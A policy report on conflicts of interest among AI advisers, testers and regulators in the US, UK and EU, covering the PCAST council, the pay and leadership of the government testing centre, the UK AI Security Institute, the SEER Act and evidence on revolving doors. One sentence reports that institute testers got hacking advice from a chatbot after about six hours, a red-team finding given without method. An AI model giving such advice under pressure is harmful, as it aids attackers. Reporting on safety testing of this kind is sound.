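Just as David Sacks was giving up his White House post, he became co-chair of the council alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The January 2025 order reserves his seat for the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the job he left, so under its original wording he would have lost the seat too. Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, predicts that the council members' advice will "miraculously end up lining their own pockets". According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, also objected to the members' conflicts of interest.

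In October 2026 the council, PCAST, got an assignment that will test these predictions. Trump had set up a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, and given it 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, says the report will cover threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

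The third area directly affects what Meta and Google may do with their models. Both companies would have to comply if the report recommended strict testing before release. If it recommended leaving the matter to developers, Zuckerberg and Brin would have helped their own companies avoid a rule. The government's side has industry links as well. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of the task force's four leaders is Scott Kupor, formerly of Andreessen's investment firm.

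Section 208 may limit what members can say. PCAST's 2019 charter made the outside members SGEs, and if the current ones have the same status, Section 208 applies to them. A general discussion of how AI might help someone build a biological weapon is probably too broad to count as a particular matter, but a detailed recommendation on testing for every frontier developer probably would count. Most of the members who understand the subject own large amounts of stock, which the exemption for committee members does not cover, so they would need waivers or have to stay out of the matter. The council can avoid most legal trouble by keeping its advice vague, but that would make the advice less useful.

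PCAST can only advise, so the real safeguard is scrutiny by whoever reads its report. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, would be the natural place to check the report's technical claims. But in November 2026 the centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If so, the officials best able to challenge the president's advisers now answer at least partly to the president's own staff.

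### The ban on grant-holders at the EPA

A rule meant to keep advisers independent can also exclude people who already are. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years, and that scientists who depended on the agency's money could not advise it freely.

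The concern had some basis, since a scientist may hesitate to criticise the office that funds their laboratory. But the ban placed no similar restriction on scientists who worked for companies the EPA regulates, and it exempted grant-holders from state, local and tribal governments. It mainly excluded university researchers, including some whom the agency had judged good enough to win competitive funding.

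Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in 2020. In February Judge Denise Cote in New York found that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for the ban, and she later struck it down. In March a federal appeals court in Boston revived another challenge. It held that judges can review whether an agency has followed FACA's rules on fair balance and improper influence, which other courts had doubted. In April an appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not explained why it abandoned its earlier view of grants, or considered that the ban might exclude the best-qualified candidates. The EPA decided not to appeal the New York ruling.

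The courts left open the possibility that a grant can bias a scientist, and an agency with better evidence might be able to defend a narrower rule. But a similar rule for AI committees would exclude many academics who study AI safety, because they depend on public grants. If it still allowed members who depend on company stock, as many of their colleagues in industry do, the committee would look independent of the government but be much less independent of the companies.

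### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act separates advice from interested parties and advice from independent experts, which American committees often mix. It creates an advisory forum with a balance of industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, whose members would be classed as representatives on an American committee. It also creates a scientific panel, whose members would be classed as special government employees (SGEs), to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

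Members of the scientific panel set up under the EU AI Act need scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An OpenAI engineer on leave, for example, could not join. Each member must also file a declaration of interests, which the Act requires to be public, whereas special government employees on American committees usually disclose theirs in confidence. The European Commission capped the panel at 60 members and invited applications in the summer of 2025.

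The Act does not list the ties that would end a member's independence. A current job at Google plainly would, but many academics have received a research grant or free computing time from an AI company, or have had students go to work for one. If the Commission excluded everyone with such ties, it would have few good candidates left, but if it ignored the ties, the panel could share the industry's outlook without having any members from industry. Public declarations at least let outsiders see which ties the Commission accepted.

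The panel's advice also carries more weight than PCAST's. It can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. Because no member works for a developer, the panel may lack inside knowledge of the newest models. To address this, the Act lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a company, which must answer accurately or risk a fine.

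## The case for paying for permanent public experts

Officials have to judge outside advice however their government collects it, so one option is to employ AI experts permanently. On this view, most conflicts of interest come from borrowing people, because a part-time adviser, a manager on leave and a fellow all have somewhere else to return to. A state that paid enough to hire its own experts, and shared them between agencies, would need to borrow far fewer. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister created what is now the UK AI Security Institute, stated the principle that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

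Permanent experts hired from industry still have ties to it, but these weaken with time. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for good still has old colleagues there and may at first own its shares, but can sell them. The American impartiality rule normally keeps a new official out of a former employer's affairs for only one year, which is half of a two-year posting but a tenth of a ten-year career. A manager on leave from a company has the same conflict until the posting ends. The case for permanent experts therefore depends on whether a government can keep them as well as hire them.

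### Paying above the normal scale

US agencies can already pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approves, according to the America First Policy Institute. They can also give yearly awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with approval. But total pay normally cannot exceed the top rate for cabinet secretaries, which is $253,100 in 2026. An engineer earning the General Schedule maximum of $197,200 could therefore receive at most another $55,900. OPM can lift the limit for posts it classes as critical, and the institute suggests doing this for some AI jobs.

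Other powers make hiring faster without raising pay. OPM has authorised agencies to fill technical AI roles until 2028 by direct hire, which skips most of the usual ranking of candidates. OPM can also exempt particular agencies or AI posts from competitive hiring under Schedules A and B. The America First Policy Institute accepts that direct hire helps an agency choose among applicants but does little to attract them.

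The proposal would copy the Pentagon's authority to hire "highly qualified experts", whom the department can pay outside the regular range. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. The Pentagon's version limits appointments to five years, with a possible one-year extension, which is much longer than a fellowship but too short for a career.

Financial regulators are the main precedent for permanent staff on better pay. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress let the federal bank regulators set salaries outside the General Schedule. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom in 2002. The regulators must consult one another and try to keep their pay comparable, which limits bidding wars between them. The Commission also bars its staff from owning shares in the firms it directly regulates.

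Bank regulators raise most of their money from the banks they oversee. Congress could fund an AI testing body the same way, but a handful of developers would supply nearly all its budget. Congress would need to set the fee by law so that no company could bargain over it after a bad test result.

### Government fellowships and details

The government has also run its own fellowships, which avoid the disputes over donors. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which began in 2012, recruits experienced technologists, while the US Digital Corps, launched in 2021, recruits people early in their careers. The General Services Administration runs both and places the fellows in other agencies. The Digital Corps is better suited to building a permanent staff because it was designed to lead to a permanent job.

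Agencies can share the experts they already have through details, which are temporary postings to another office. A department can detail staff internally for renewable periods of up to 120 days. For a detail to another agency, the two agencies usually sign an agreement and the host reimburses the salary. A detailee from the Energy Department who helps CAISI test a model has no outside employer to please, and neither agency has to recruit anyone. But the lending office loses that person during the detail, which matters when the few federal AI teams are already overextended.

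| Route | Pay ceiling | Term | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule job with bonuses | $197,200 in salary and $253,100 in total (2026) | Usually permanent | The employing agency |
| Critical position pay | Above the normal total, if OPM agrees | As long as the approval lasts | The employing agency |
| Pentagon's highly qualified experts | Extra payments outside the regular range | Five years, plus one | The Pentagon |
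| Financial regulator | Each regulator sets its own | Usually permanent | The regulator |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | General Schedule maximum | One year, extendable | The host agency |
| US Digital Corps | Junior General Schedule grades | Two years, with a route to a permanent job | The host agency |
| Detail | The employee's existing pay | Up to 120 days at a time within a department; by agreement between agencies | The host office |

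### The hiring drive and the losses of 2025

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told agencies to hire specialists quickly, using direct hire, Schedule A and both fellowships. Agencies had hired more than 150 people by April 2024, more than 200 by July and about 250 in the first year. The Department of Homeland Security set out to recruit 50 for its own AI corps. The totals included people in supporting roles, so fewer could have tested a frontier model. Even so, the hiring drive showed that the government could attract AI staff without matching company pay.

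The federal government did not keep its technologists for long. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and froze most federal hiring, and in February agencies began dismissing employees who were still on probation. Probation usually lasts a year, and longer for some excepted posts, so new recruits had the least protection. The US Digital Service, a White House technology team, lost about 40 staff to dismissals that month after becoming part of Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme. Another 21 resigned in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, which had about 90 employees. These departures were a small part of that year's loss of more than 20,000 federal technologists.

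Anyone considering a federal AI job can see what happened to these people. A higher salary would have done little for a recruit whom the next president could dismiss within months. The Tech Force then had to start recruiting from the companies again.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has gone furthest in building a public team that can test frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the institute's *About* page. Jade Leung, its technology chief until September 2026, had led a governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

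The AI Security Institute pays well by civil service standards. Its 2026 job notice, *Expression of Interest*, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of the range, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance" for scarce skills. The allowance lets the institute nearly double someone's salary without moving them to a higher civil service grade. The institute has offered to go above £145,000 for a research director.

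Besides pay, the institute had to compete on hiring speed, because AI companies normally take a recruit from application to first day in a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute avoided the slower official process. From 2024 the commission, which polices fair and open competition for government jobs, gave the institute advance approval to fill certain kinds of post without such a competition. In return the institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report on how it used the approvals. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, whereas CAISI accepts only US citizens.

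The institute's results are good evidence that public employees can do this work. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its testers recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside America with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

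Britain's AI Security Institute is weaker evidence for permanent careers, because the institution is permanent but its experts may keep changing. The commission describes its exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", and some of the staff who turned down multimillion-dollar packages call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". In one advertisement for a research director, the institute asked for a stay of only 12 months. By November 2026 its chief scientist and one of its research directors had left those posts, according to its *Careers* page. Matt Clifford, who helped build the institute's predecessor, has joined Anthropic.

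The institute also depends on the companies it tests. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their best models. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could share less with it next time. Higher salaries would not change this, though a legal right to test models would.

### Hogarth's shares and the British rules

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic, became the institute's first chair in June 2023, when it was still a taskforce. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, the science department that housed the institute, lists four investments that fell directly within the institute's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department had not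 considered it in scope.

The department fixed the sale price at the shares' value when Hogarth took office, even though the sales came later, so he could not profit from anything he did or learned as chair. He gave up a large gain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A $10,000 stake at the lower valuation would have grown to $3.75 million if Anthropic had issued no new shares, though new shares would have reduced the actual gain. He told The New York Times that he had a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all".

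Hogarth kept some business ties. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope. He could still hold a passive minority interest in a fund that owned such companies. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a stake, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. The department published these terms and named the companies, but did not disclose the value of his shares. Even so, the public could see much more of his holdings than of David Sacks's while Sacks's disclosure form was confidential.

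The UK government set similar but more flexible terms for a member of the institute's advisory board. If the department's top official approved a request to sell shares, that official would also decide whether the member could keep any gain made since the day before the appointment. The member had to stay out of all public purchasing decisions, not just those involving companies they had invested in.

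Ordinary staff come under the Cabinet Office's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, which applies to every grade and to both fixed-term and permanent staff. It requires declarations before appointment, on moving to a new role and every year. How well such rules work depends on each organisation. In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), 91% of public bodies required a yearly declaration from senior staff, but only 40% required one from everyone, and 83% thought their own systems could still improve. A gap below senior level would matter in AI testing, because a junior engineer may design the test that determines whether a model looks dangerous.

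### CAISSI's small budget and missing director

CAISI does similar work with $10 million, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. The $10 million comes out of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for 2026, of which $55 million was for AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* makes the $55 million a minimum and the $10 million a maximum.

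The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House forced out director Collin Burns days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since also served as the centre's acting director.

In December 2025 the centre was looking for engineers, biologists and security experts, through federal jobs, guest research posts and work with nonprofits. By 30 September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

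Officially, CAISI reports to the director of NIST. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The plan fits former officials' account in November that the centre reported informally to a White House office.

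### Independent of companies but not of politicians

A serious objection to relying on permanent staff is that a CAISI scientist with no shares and no plans to join a company may still work for someone who does not want bad news about American AI. Critics told ABC News that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Companies could then influence a test through the president's advisers without having any tie to the tester. Kratsios, for example, co-chairs the science council whose members include the heads of Meta and Nvidia.

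Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders would struggle to tell if it had. Federal car safety researchers publish the data from their crash tests, so a manufacturer or a critic can challenge the findings.

Other people think the move could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were being brought closer to the president's staff who make AI decisions because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. This argument has some merit. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, it did not name the centre among the agencies developing it. A testing body has no effect if nobody consults it, however independent it is. But as of November, the centre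 had not received the extra money.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can have close ties to political leaders and still publish research. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). During that time the institute had a large budget and continued to publish research. But it still keeps much of its work private, and Parliament has found it hard to question. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a request to meet, then offered a date when members of Parliament would be away.

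Legal protection would help more than distance from the White House. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, wants Congress to establish the centre in law and protect its mission from political turnover, because it fears what a later administration might do. Trump's critics could want the same law to protect the centre from him. The law could also require the centre to publish its results, apart from details that would help an attacker. Job security makes it safer for testers to report that a model failed, although the institute complains elsewhere that federal employees are too hard to fire.

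### What 100 experts would cost

The British pay scale gives a low estimate of the cost of a permanent team. At the top of the scale, the institute pays each person £145,000 plus a pension contribution of £21,613, which is 28.97% of the £74,605 base. That comes to £166,613 each, or £16.7 million for 100 people. This is $22.4 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, about $1.34 to the pound. The middle estimate in the table uses a salary of £110,000 and a base of £61,620.

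| Basis | Cost per person per year | Cost of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, middle of the scale, with pension | £127,851 | $17.2 million |
| British institute, top of the scale, with pension | £166,613 | $22.4 million |
| General Schedule maximum, salary only | $197,200 | $19.7 million |
| Median software engineer in the AI industry, from the America First Policy Institute | $500,000 | $50 million |
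| Anthropic's average staff cost, $106,920 a month for 12 months | $1,283,040 | $128.3 million |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The institute puts the median engineer's pay at "over $500,000", so $50 million is a minimum. Anthropic's average includes stock and comes from a single quarter. None of the estimates includes offices or the computing power needed to run the tests.

Employing 300 permanent specialists at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year. That is fifteen times CAISI's budget but only about 8% of NIST's, so the country could afford it if Congress wanted to, although LawAI thought hundreds of permanent specialists too expensive. Matching Anthropic's pay is much less realistic. Each tester would cost about five times a cabinet secretary's salary, and the government still couldn't offer shares that might be worth a fortune.

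Britain's record suggests that governments don't need to match company pay. Its institute built a team on a fraction of that pay by offering early access to unreleased models, quick hiring and work that people thought important. It may attract people who are already rich or unusually worried about AI, and it may not keep them for long. For CAISI, a lack of money is a more immediate problem than the salary cap. If it spent its whole budget on salaries at the General Schedule maximum, it could employ about 50 people and would have nothing left for computers. Congress could enlarge the team considerably by raising its budget, without changing any pay law.

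## The case for keeping people with industry ties out

Even a well-paid permanent team would probably recruit heavily from AI companies. Some campaigners and legislators want stricter limits on who can join. The strictest view is that nobody who owns part of an AI company, works for one or used to work for one should help govern the industry. Public Citizen, the Revolving Door Project and the Project On Government Oversight have mostly criticized current ties, such as shares, outside jobs and donors' money, but their arguments could also justify excluding people with past ties.

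### Why small ties might matter

Industry ties can bias testers without their noticing. Testing a frontier model involves many judgement calls, such as which dangers to look for, how long to keep attacking a safeguard and whether a partial failure is worth reporting. A tester with a few shares in the company or several friends there might give it the benefit of the doubt each time and sincerely believe the result was fair. The conflict-of-interest rules exempt very small shareholdings, and disclosing a friendship would not show which calls it had affected. Most of the research on how far ties change decisions comes from other fields.

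Critics also doubt that ethics rules constrain powerful officials. The Revolving Door Project points out that special government employees count their own days, decide what counts as a day, and can exceed the 130-day limit without anyone being required to remove them. Officials with large holdings have the most need for ethics waivers, and those close to the president have the best chance of getting one, as David Sacks did. Still, White House waivers are rare, so they have not made the ethics rules meaningless.

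The last argument is that industry ties can undermine public trust even if nobody is biased. Public Citizen's *Letter of Support for Special Government Employee Ethics Enforcement & Reform Act* (2025) opens with a reminder from the Congressional Research Service that officials "are expected to put the government's interests ahead of their own". If CAISSI cleared a model and the lead tester turned out to own shares in its developer, people might not believe the finding even if it was correct. This is a serious problem for a centre whose influence depends on people believing its results. But the public would also have little reason to trust a tester who did not understand the model.

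### Three theories of capture

Scholars have described several ways an industry can come to control its regulator. A bar on people with industry ties would work well against one of them, partly against another and badly against a third.

**Capture by reward.** The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Regulation can make a company richer, for instance by keeping competitors out, so companies have a reason to seek it. In return, they can offer politicians and officials rewards such as donations and jobs. The public loses, but each person loses too little to organise against it. Stigler's theory predicts too much regulation of newcomers, and later researchers extended it to rules that are too weak. Barring people with shares or company salaries removes the most direct rewards, though an official with no ties can still hope for an industry job afterwards.

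James Kwak, a law professor, argued in 2013 that financial regulators could adopt the industry's view even when they gain nothing from it. They might identify with bankers, know them socially or look up to them. Keeping former AI company employees out of government would reduce the first two influences, but perhaps not the third. An official who has never trained a model may be more impressed by a famous AI executive than someone who used to work with that executive would be.

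A regulator may also be captured because it relies on companies for its facts. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, policymakers who recognise that they don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and those people work for the dominant companies. AI is especially vulnerable, according to the article, because it changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the knowledge and resources. A bar on hiring from industry would worsen this dependence by leaving the agency with fewer people able to check what companies tell it.

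Wendy Wagner, another law professor, described a version in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical information than anyone else can process. Public comments on AI show little sign of this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Allowing for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the paper counted citations, and a company's most valuable information may be what it knows about its own unreleased models, which it can withhold.

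### How AI companies influence policy

The best-known study of capture in American AI policy dates from early 2024, before the present administration and most of the events described here. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models, so the interviews show how outsiders saw the companies' influence.

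Most of the experts did not think the companies had already captured US policy, though many were worried about how much influence they had. Contrary to Stigler's original model, the majority feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. The experts most often raised these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
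| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The revolving door is not among the six channels. Some experts thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to enforce. Barring people with industry ties from government jobs would do little about most of the channels the experts raised more often. For example, a company can set the agenda at a dinner with officials who have never worked in industry, and this may be easier if the officials can't tell when the company is leaving something out.

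One expert also told Wei and colleagues that the government's conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics officers did not know the companies or the kinds of jobs in them. Training those officers better would cost less than a ban on hiring people with industry ties, and it would not exclude anyone without a conflict.

It is also hard to agree on what counts as capture. Wei and colleagues define it as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, but their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. A former congressional staffer said that adding technical staff sometimes made Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme rules. A campaigner might call that capture, but an engineer might say Congress had learned which rules would not work.

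A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), covers more cases but cannot settle the matter either. It groups the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Ten were revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official had a stake in a company while in office.

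These cases appeared in 24% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 5% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. People who follow capture closely may therefore overestimate how common they are. The labels also involved a lot of judgement. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

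### The bills and other proposals

The most drastic proposal is to abolish special government employee (SGE) status. In a Public Citizen statement on Common Dreams, Jon Golinger, who wrote the group's report on SGEs, said Congress should "radically" reform the law or eliminate it. Abolition would end the exemption that lets part-time advisers keep outside salaries. But most SGEs sit on advisory committees and have little power, so abolition would mainly affect people the critics are not worried about. Agencies could also turn to contractors instead.

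Public Citizen has also backed a narrower reform, the *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025*, or SEER Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren (S. 1491) and Representative Melanie Stansbury (H.R. 2894) introduced it on the same day in April 2025. The bill focuses on SGEs with more power and mostly leaves ordinary committee members alone.

| Subject | Present law | SEER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics waivers | The agency consults the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) but decides for itself | OGE must agree, and the waiver must go online within 14 days |
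| Financial disclosure | Usually confidential | Public, except for junior staff and ordinary committee members |
| Days worked | No public count | A public database with a running total and the reason for SGE status |
| General ethics rules | Looser than for regular employees | The same as for regular employees after 60 days |
| Outside pay for government work | Allowed | Barred after 130 days |

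The bill would also stop SGEs who own or run a large company from dealing officially with any agency that regulates the company, contracts with it or is taking enforcement action against it. "Large" includes any company whose market value or revenue averaged more than $1 billion over three years. Warren and Stansbury aimed the bill at Elon Musk, whom both named in a statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

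The SEER Act would not keep most AI engineers out. An OpenAI engineer who worked at CAISI two days a week would serve about 104 days a year, so they could keep their OpenAI salary but would have to publish their finances. The ban on dealing with agencies would apply only if the Office of Government Ethics decided that ordinary shareholders "own" a company. The bill would also extend section 208 to parts of a broad policy that affect a special government employee's outside employer. The engineer could still work on a national plan for AI in schools, but not on a section about buying OpenAI's chatbots.

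Requiring OGE's agreement is a limited check on waivers because a president can dismiss the office's director, as Trump did in 2025. Publication may be more reliable, because outsiders could see a weak justification within two weeks. The bill has little chance for now. PolicySoup's *S. 1491 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the Senate version still in committee. All the original sponsors in both chambers were Democrats, and both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

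Representative John Larson's Ending DOGE Conflicts bill also concerns transparency. His office says it would cover any employee, including a special government employee, with a financial interest in government contracts.

The SEER Act's disclosure and waiver rules would not ban officials from owning shares in the industry they oversee. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has such a ban for the firms it directly regulates, and CAISSI could use a similar one. A ban covering a short list of frontier developers and their main suppliers would address most of the risk. Former employees could still join if they gave up their stock.

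### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its testing centre, then called CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* attributes that explanation to reports at the time.

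The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Two months earlier, the administration had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

The Commerce Department gave a different account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. While Burns was still completing the steps to join, the department picked Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership.

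That account became harder to believe in July, when Fall resigned. A Commerce official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been meant to be temporary. If so, the department had replaced its chosen director with a stopgap. The department may simply have been disorganised, but it does not seem to have made the change because it found a better long-term candidate.

Conflicts of interest could have been a legitimate concern. Any Anthropic shares Burns still owned would have been a problem under section 208, and the impartiality rule might have kept him out of tests of the company's models for up to a year. A deputy could have overseen those tests, but that is an awkward arrangement for the head of a small testing centre.

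However, the department did not give Mitchell either reason. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, yet the reports cite only his link to Anthropic as the reason. The same administration had let Sacks keep hundreds of AI-linked investments, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is a former executive of the data supplier Scale AI. Holding the head of a testing centre to a higher standard than a policy adviser would be reasonable, because the centre judges particular companies' products. But nobody in the administration is known to have made that argument, and the objection was probably to Anthropic in particular.

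In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed hostility to Burns's former employer. He asked for the department's specific justification.

Supporters of a strict bar could reply that it would have excluded both Burns and Sacks. This is a good argument for a written rule that applies to every company. Officials who decide case by case which ties matter can overlook an ally's investments and reject a qualified researcher because the president dislikes the researcher's former employer.

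### Who would be left

The main objection to a full ban on hiring people with industry ties is that it would exclude most of the people who can do the work. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders were unaffiliated with industry and would stay out of it after leaving government. Wei and colleagues concluded that governments must balance limits on moves between government and industry against their need for technical expertise.

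Universities would not easily fill the gap. Birhane and colleagues describe academics who draw company salaries while publishing under their university's name, and doctoral programmes that companies sponsor. Another of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a group of researchers, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large percentage had. A ban on anyone who had ever taken an industry grant, internship or job would therefore also exclude many of the industry's best-informed critics.

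The British AI Security Institute is the strongest evidence against banning everyone with industry ties. It has perhaps done more than any other public body to find faults in AI companies' models, and a ban that covered past ties would have excluded its first chair, former technology chief and former chief scientist.

A bar on current industry ties is easier to defend than a permanent bar on anyone who has worked in the industry. Anyone who judges a company's model would have to have sold their shares in AI developers, left the company payroll and given up any right to return. The British institute's first chair met much of this standard when he sold his Anthropic shares. The government would still lose people who could not afford to give up their unvested stock, and it would have to replace them with better-paid permanent staff or train its own. It would lose less by applying a stricter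 rule to directors than to the engineers who design the tests, because directors mainly need to manage scientists and can come from elsewhere in government.

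## Do officials with industry ties decide differently?

No study has measured whether industry ties change the decisions of officials who test or regulate AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that could check AI systems, calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements. The closest study, by Birhane and colleagues, catalogued how companies influence regulation but did not compare the decisions of officials with and without ties.

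Such a study would be hard to carry out because researchers would need many similar decisions, the name of the official behind each one, and a way to find out later which decisions were right. CAISSI tests a small number of models and no longer publishes its research on their safety. The best evidence therefore comes from bodies that make many comparable decisions and keep good records, such as the US patent office and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

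It is unclear whether ties would matter more or less in AI than in patent examination. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to many others, while a tester who fails an OpenAI model has annoyed one of the few companies that pay top salaries for their skills. The pay rise is also much larger for someone moving from CAISI to Anthropic than for a patent examiner with two years' experience, who earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 and could start at a law firm on $100,000 to $160,000. But AI companies are so short of experts that a good tester may get offers however tough they were.

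### Favours and displays of skill

An official who hopes to join a company could improve their chances by going easy on it (the favour hypothesis) or by doing the job so well that the company wants their expertise (the skill hypothesis). An official may do a favour without any secret deal, simply by not irritating someone they are about to ask for a job.

Which approach pays off depends on what the company wants. If it needs someone who understands a complex subject, officials gain by learning the subject and enforcing the rules vigorously. If it wants someone who can influence former colleagues, they gain by making friends. The two hypotheses therefore predict different behaviour:

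| What to look at | If officials do favours | If officials display skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about the future employer | Lenient | As strict as other decisions, or stricter |
| Decisions about everyone else | Unchanged | More thorough |
| Years when companies are hiring | More leniency | More effort |
| Quality of the official's work | Worse where the future employer is concerned | Better overall |

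Both can be true of the same official, who may work hard in general and still go easy on one company.

### Leniency towards future employers

The best evidence of favours comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers just over a million applications to the US patent office that ended between 2001 and 2016. The office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in each technical unit. Examiners decide largely alone, because their supervisors are too busy to check much. Law firms file most of the applications and hire many of the examiners who leave.

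Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The average grant rate was 63%.

There could be an innocent explanation. Generous examiners might happen to leave more often, or an examiner might approve a firm's applications and want to work there for the same reason, namely that the firm does good work. Tabakovic and Wollmann dealt with the first possibility by comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, while allowing for each firm's usual success rate. They then ran several checks on the second:

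- Examiners who left were also lenient to other firms in the ZIP code where they ended up working. These firms might have hired them but did not. The increase was about 5 percentage points.
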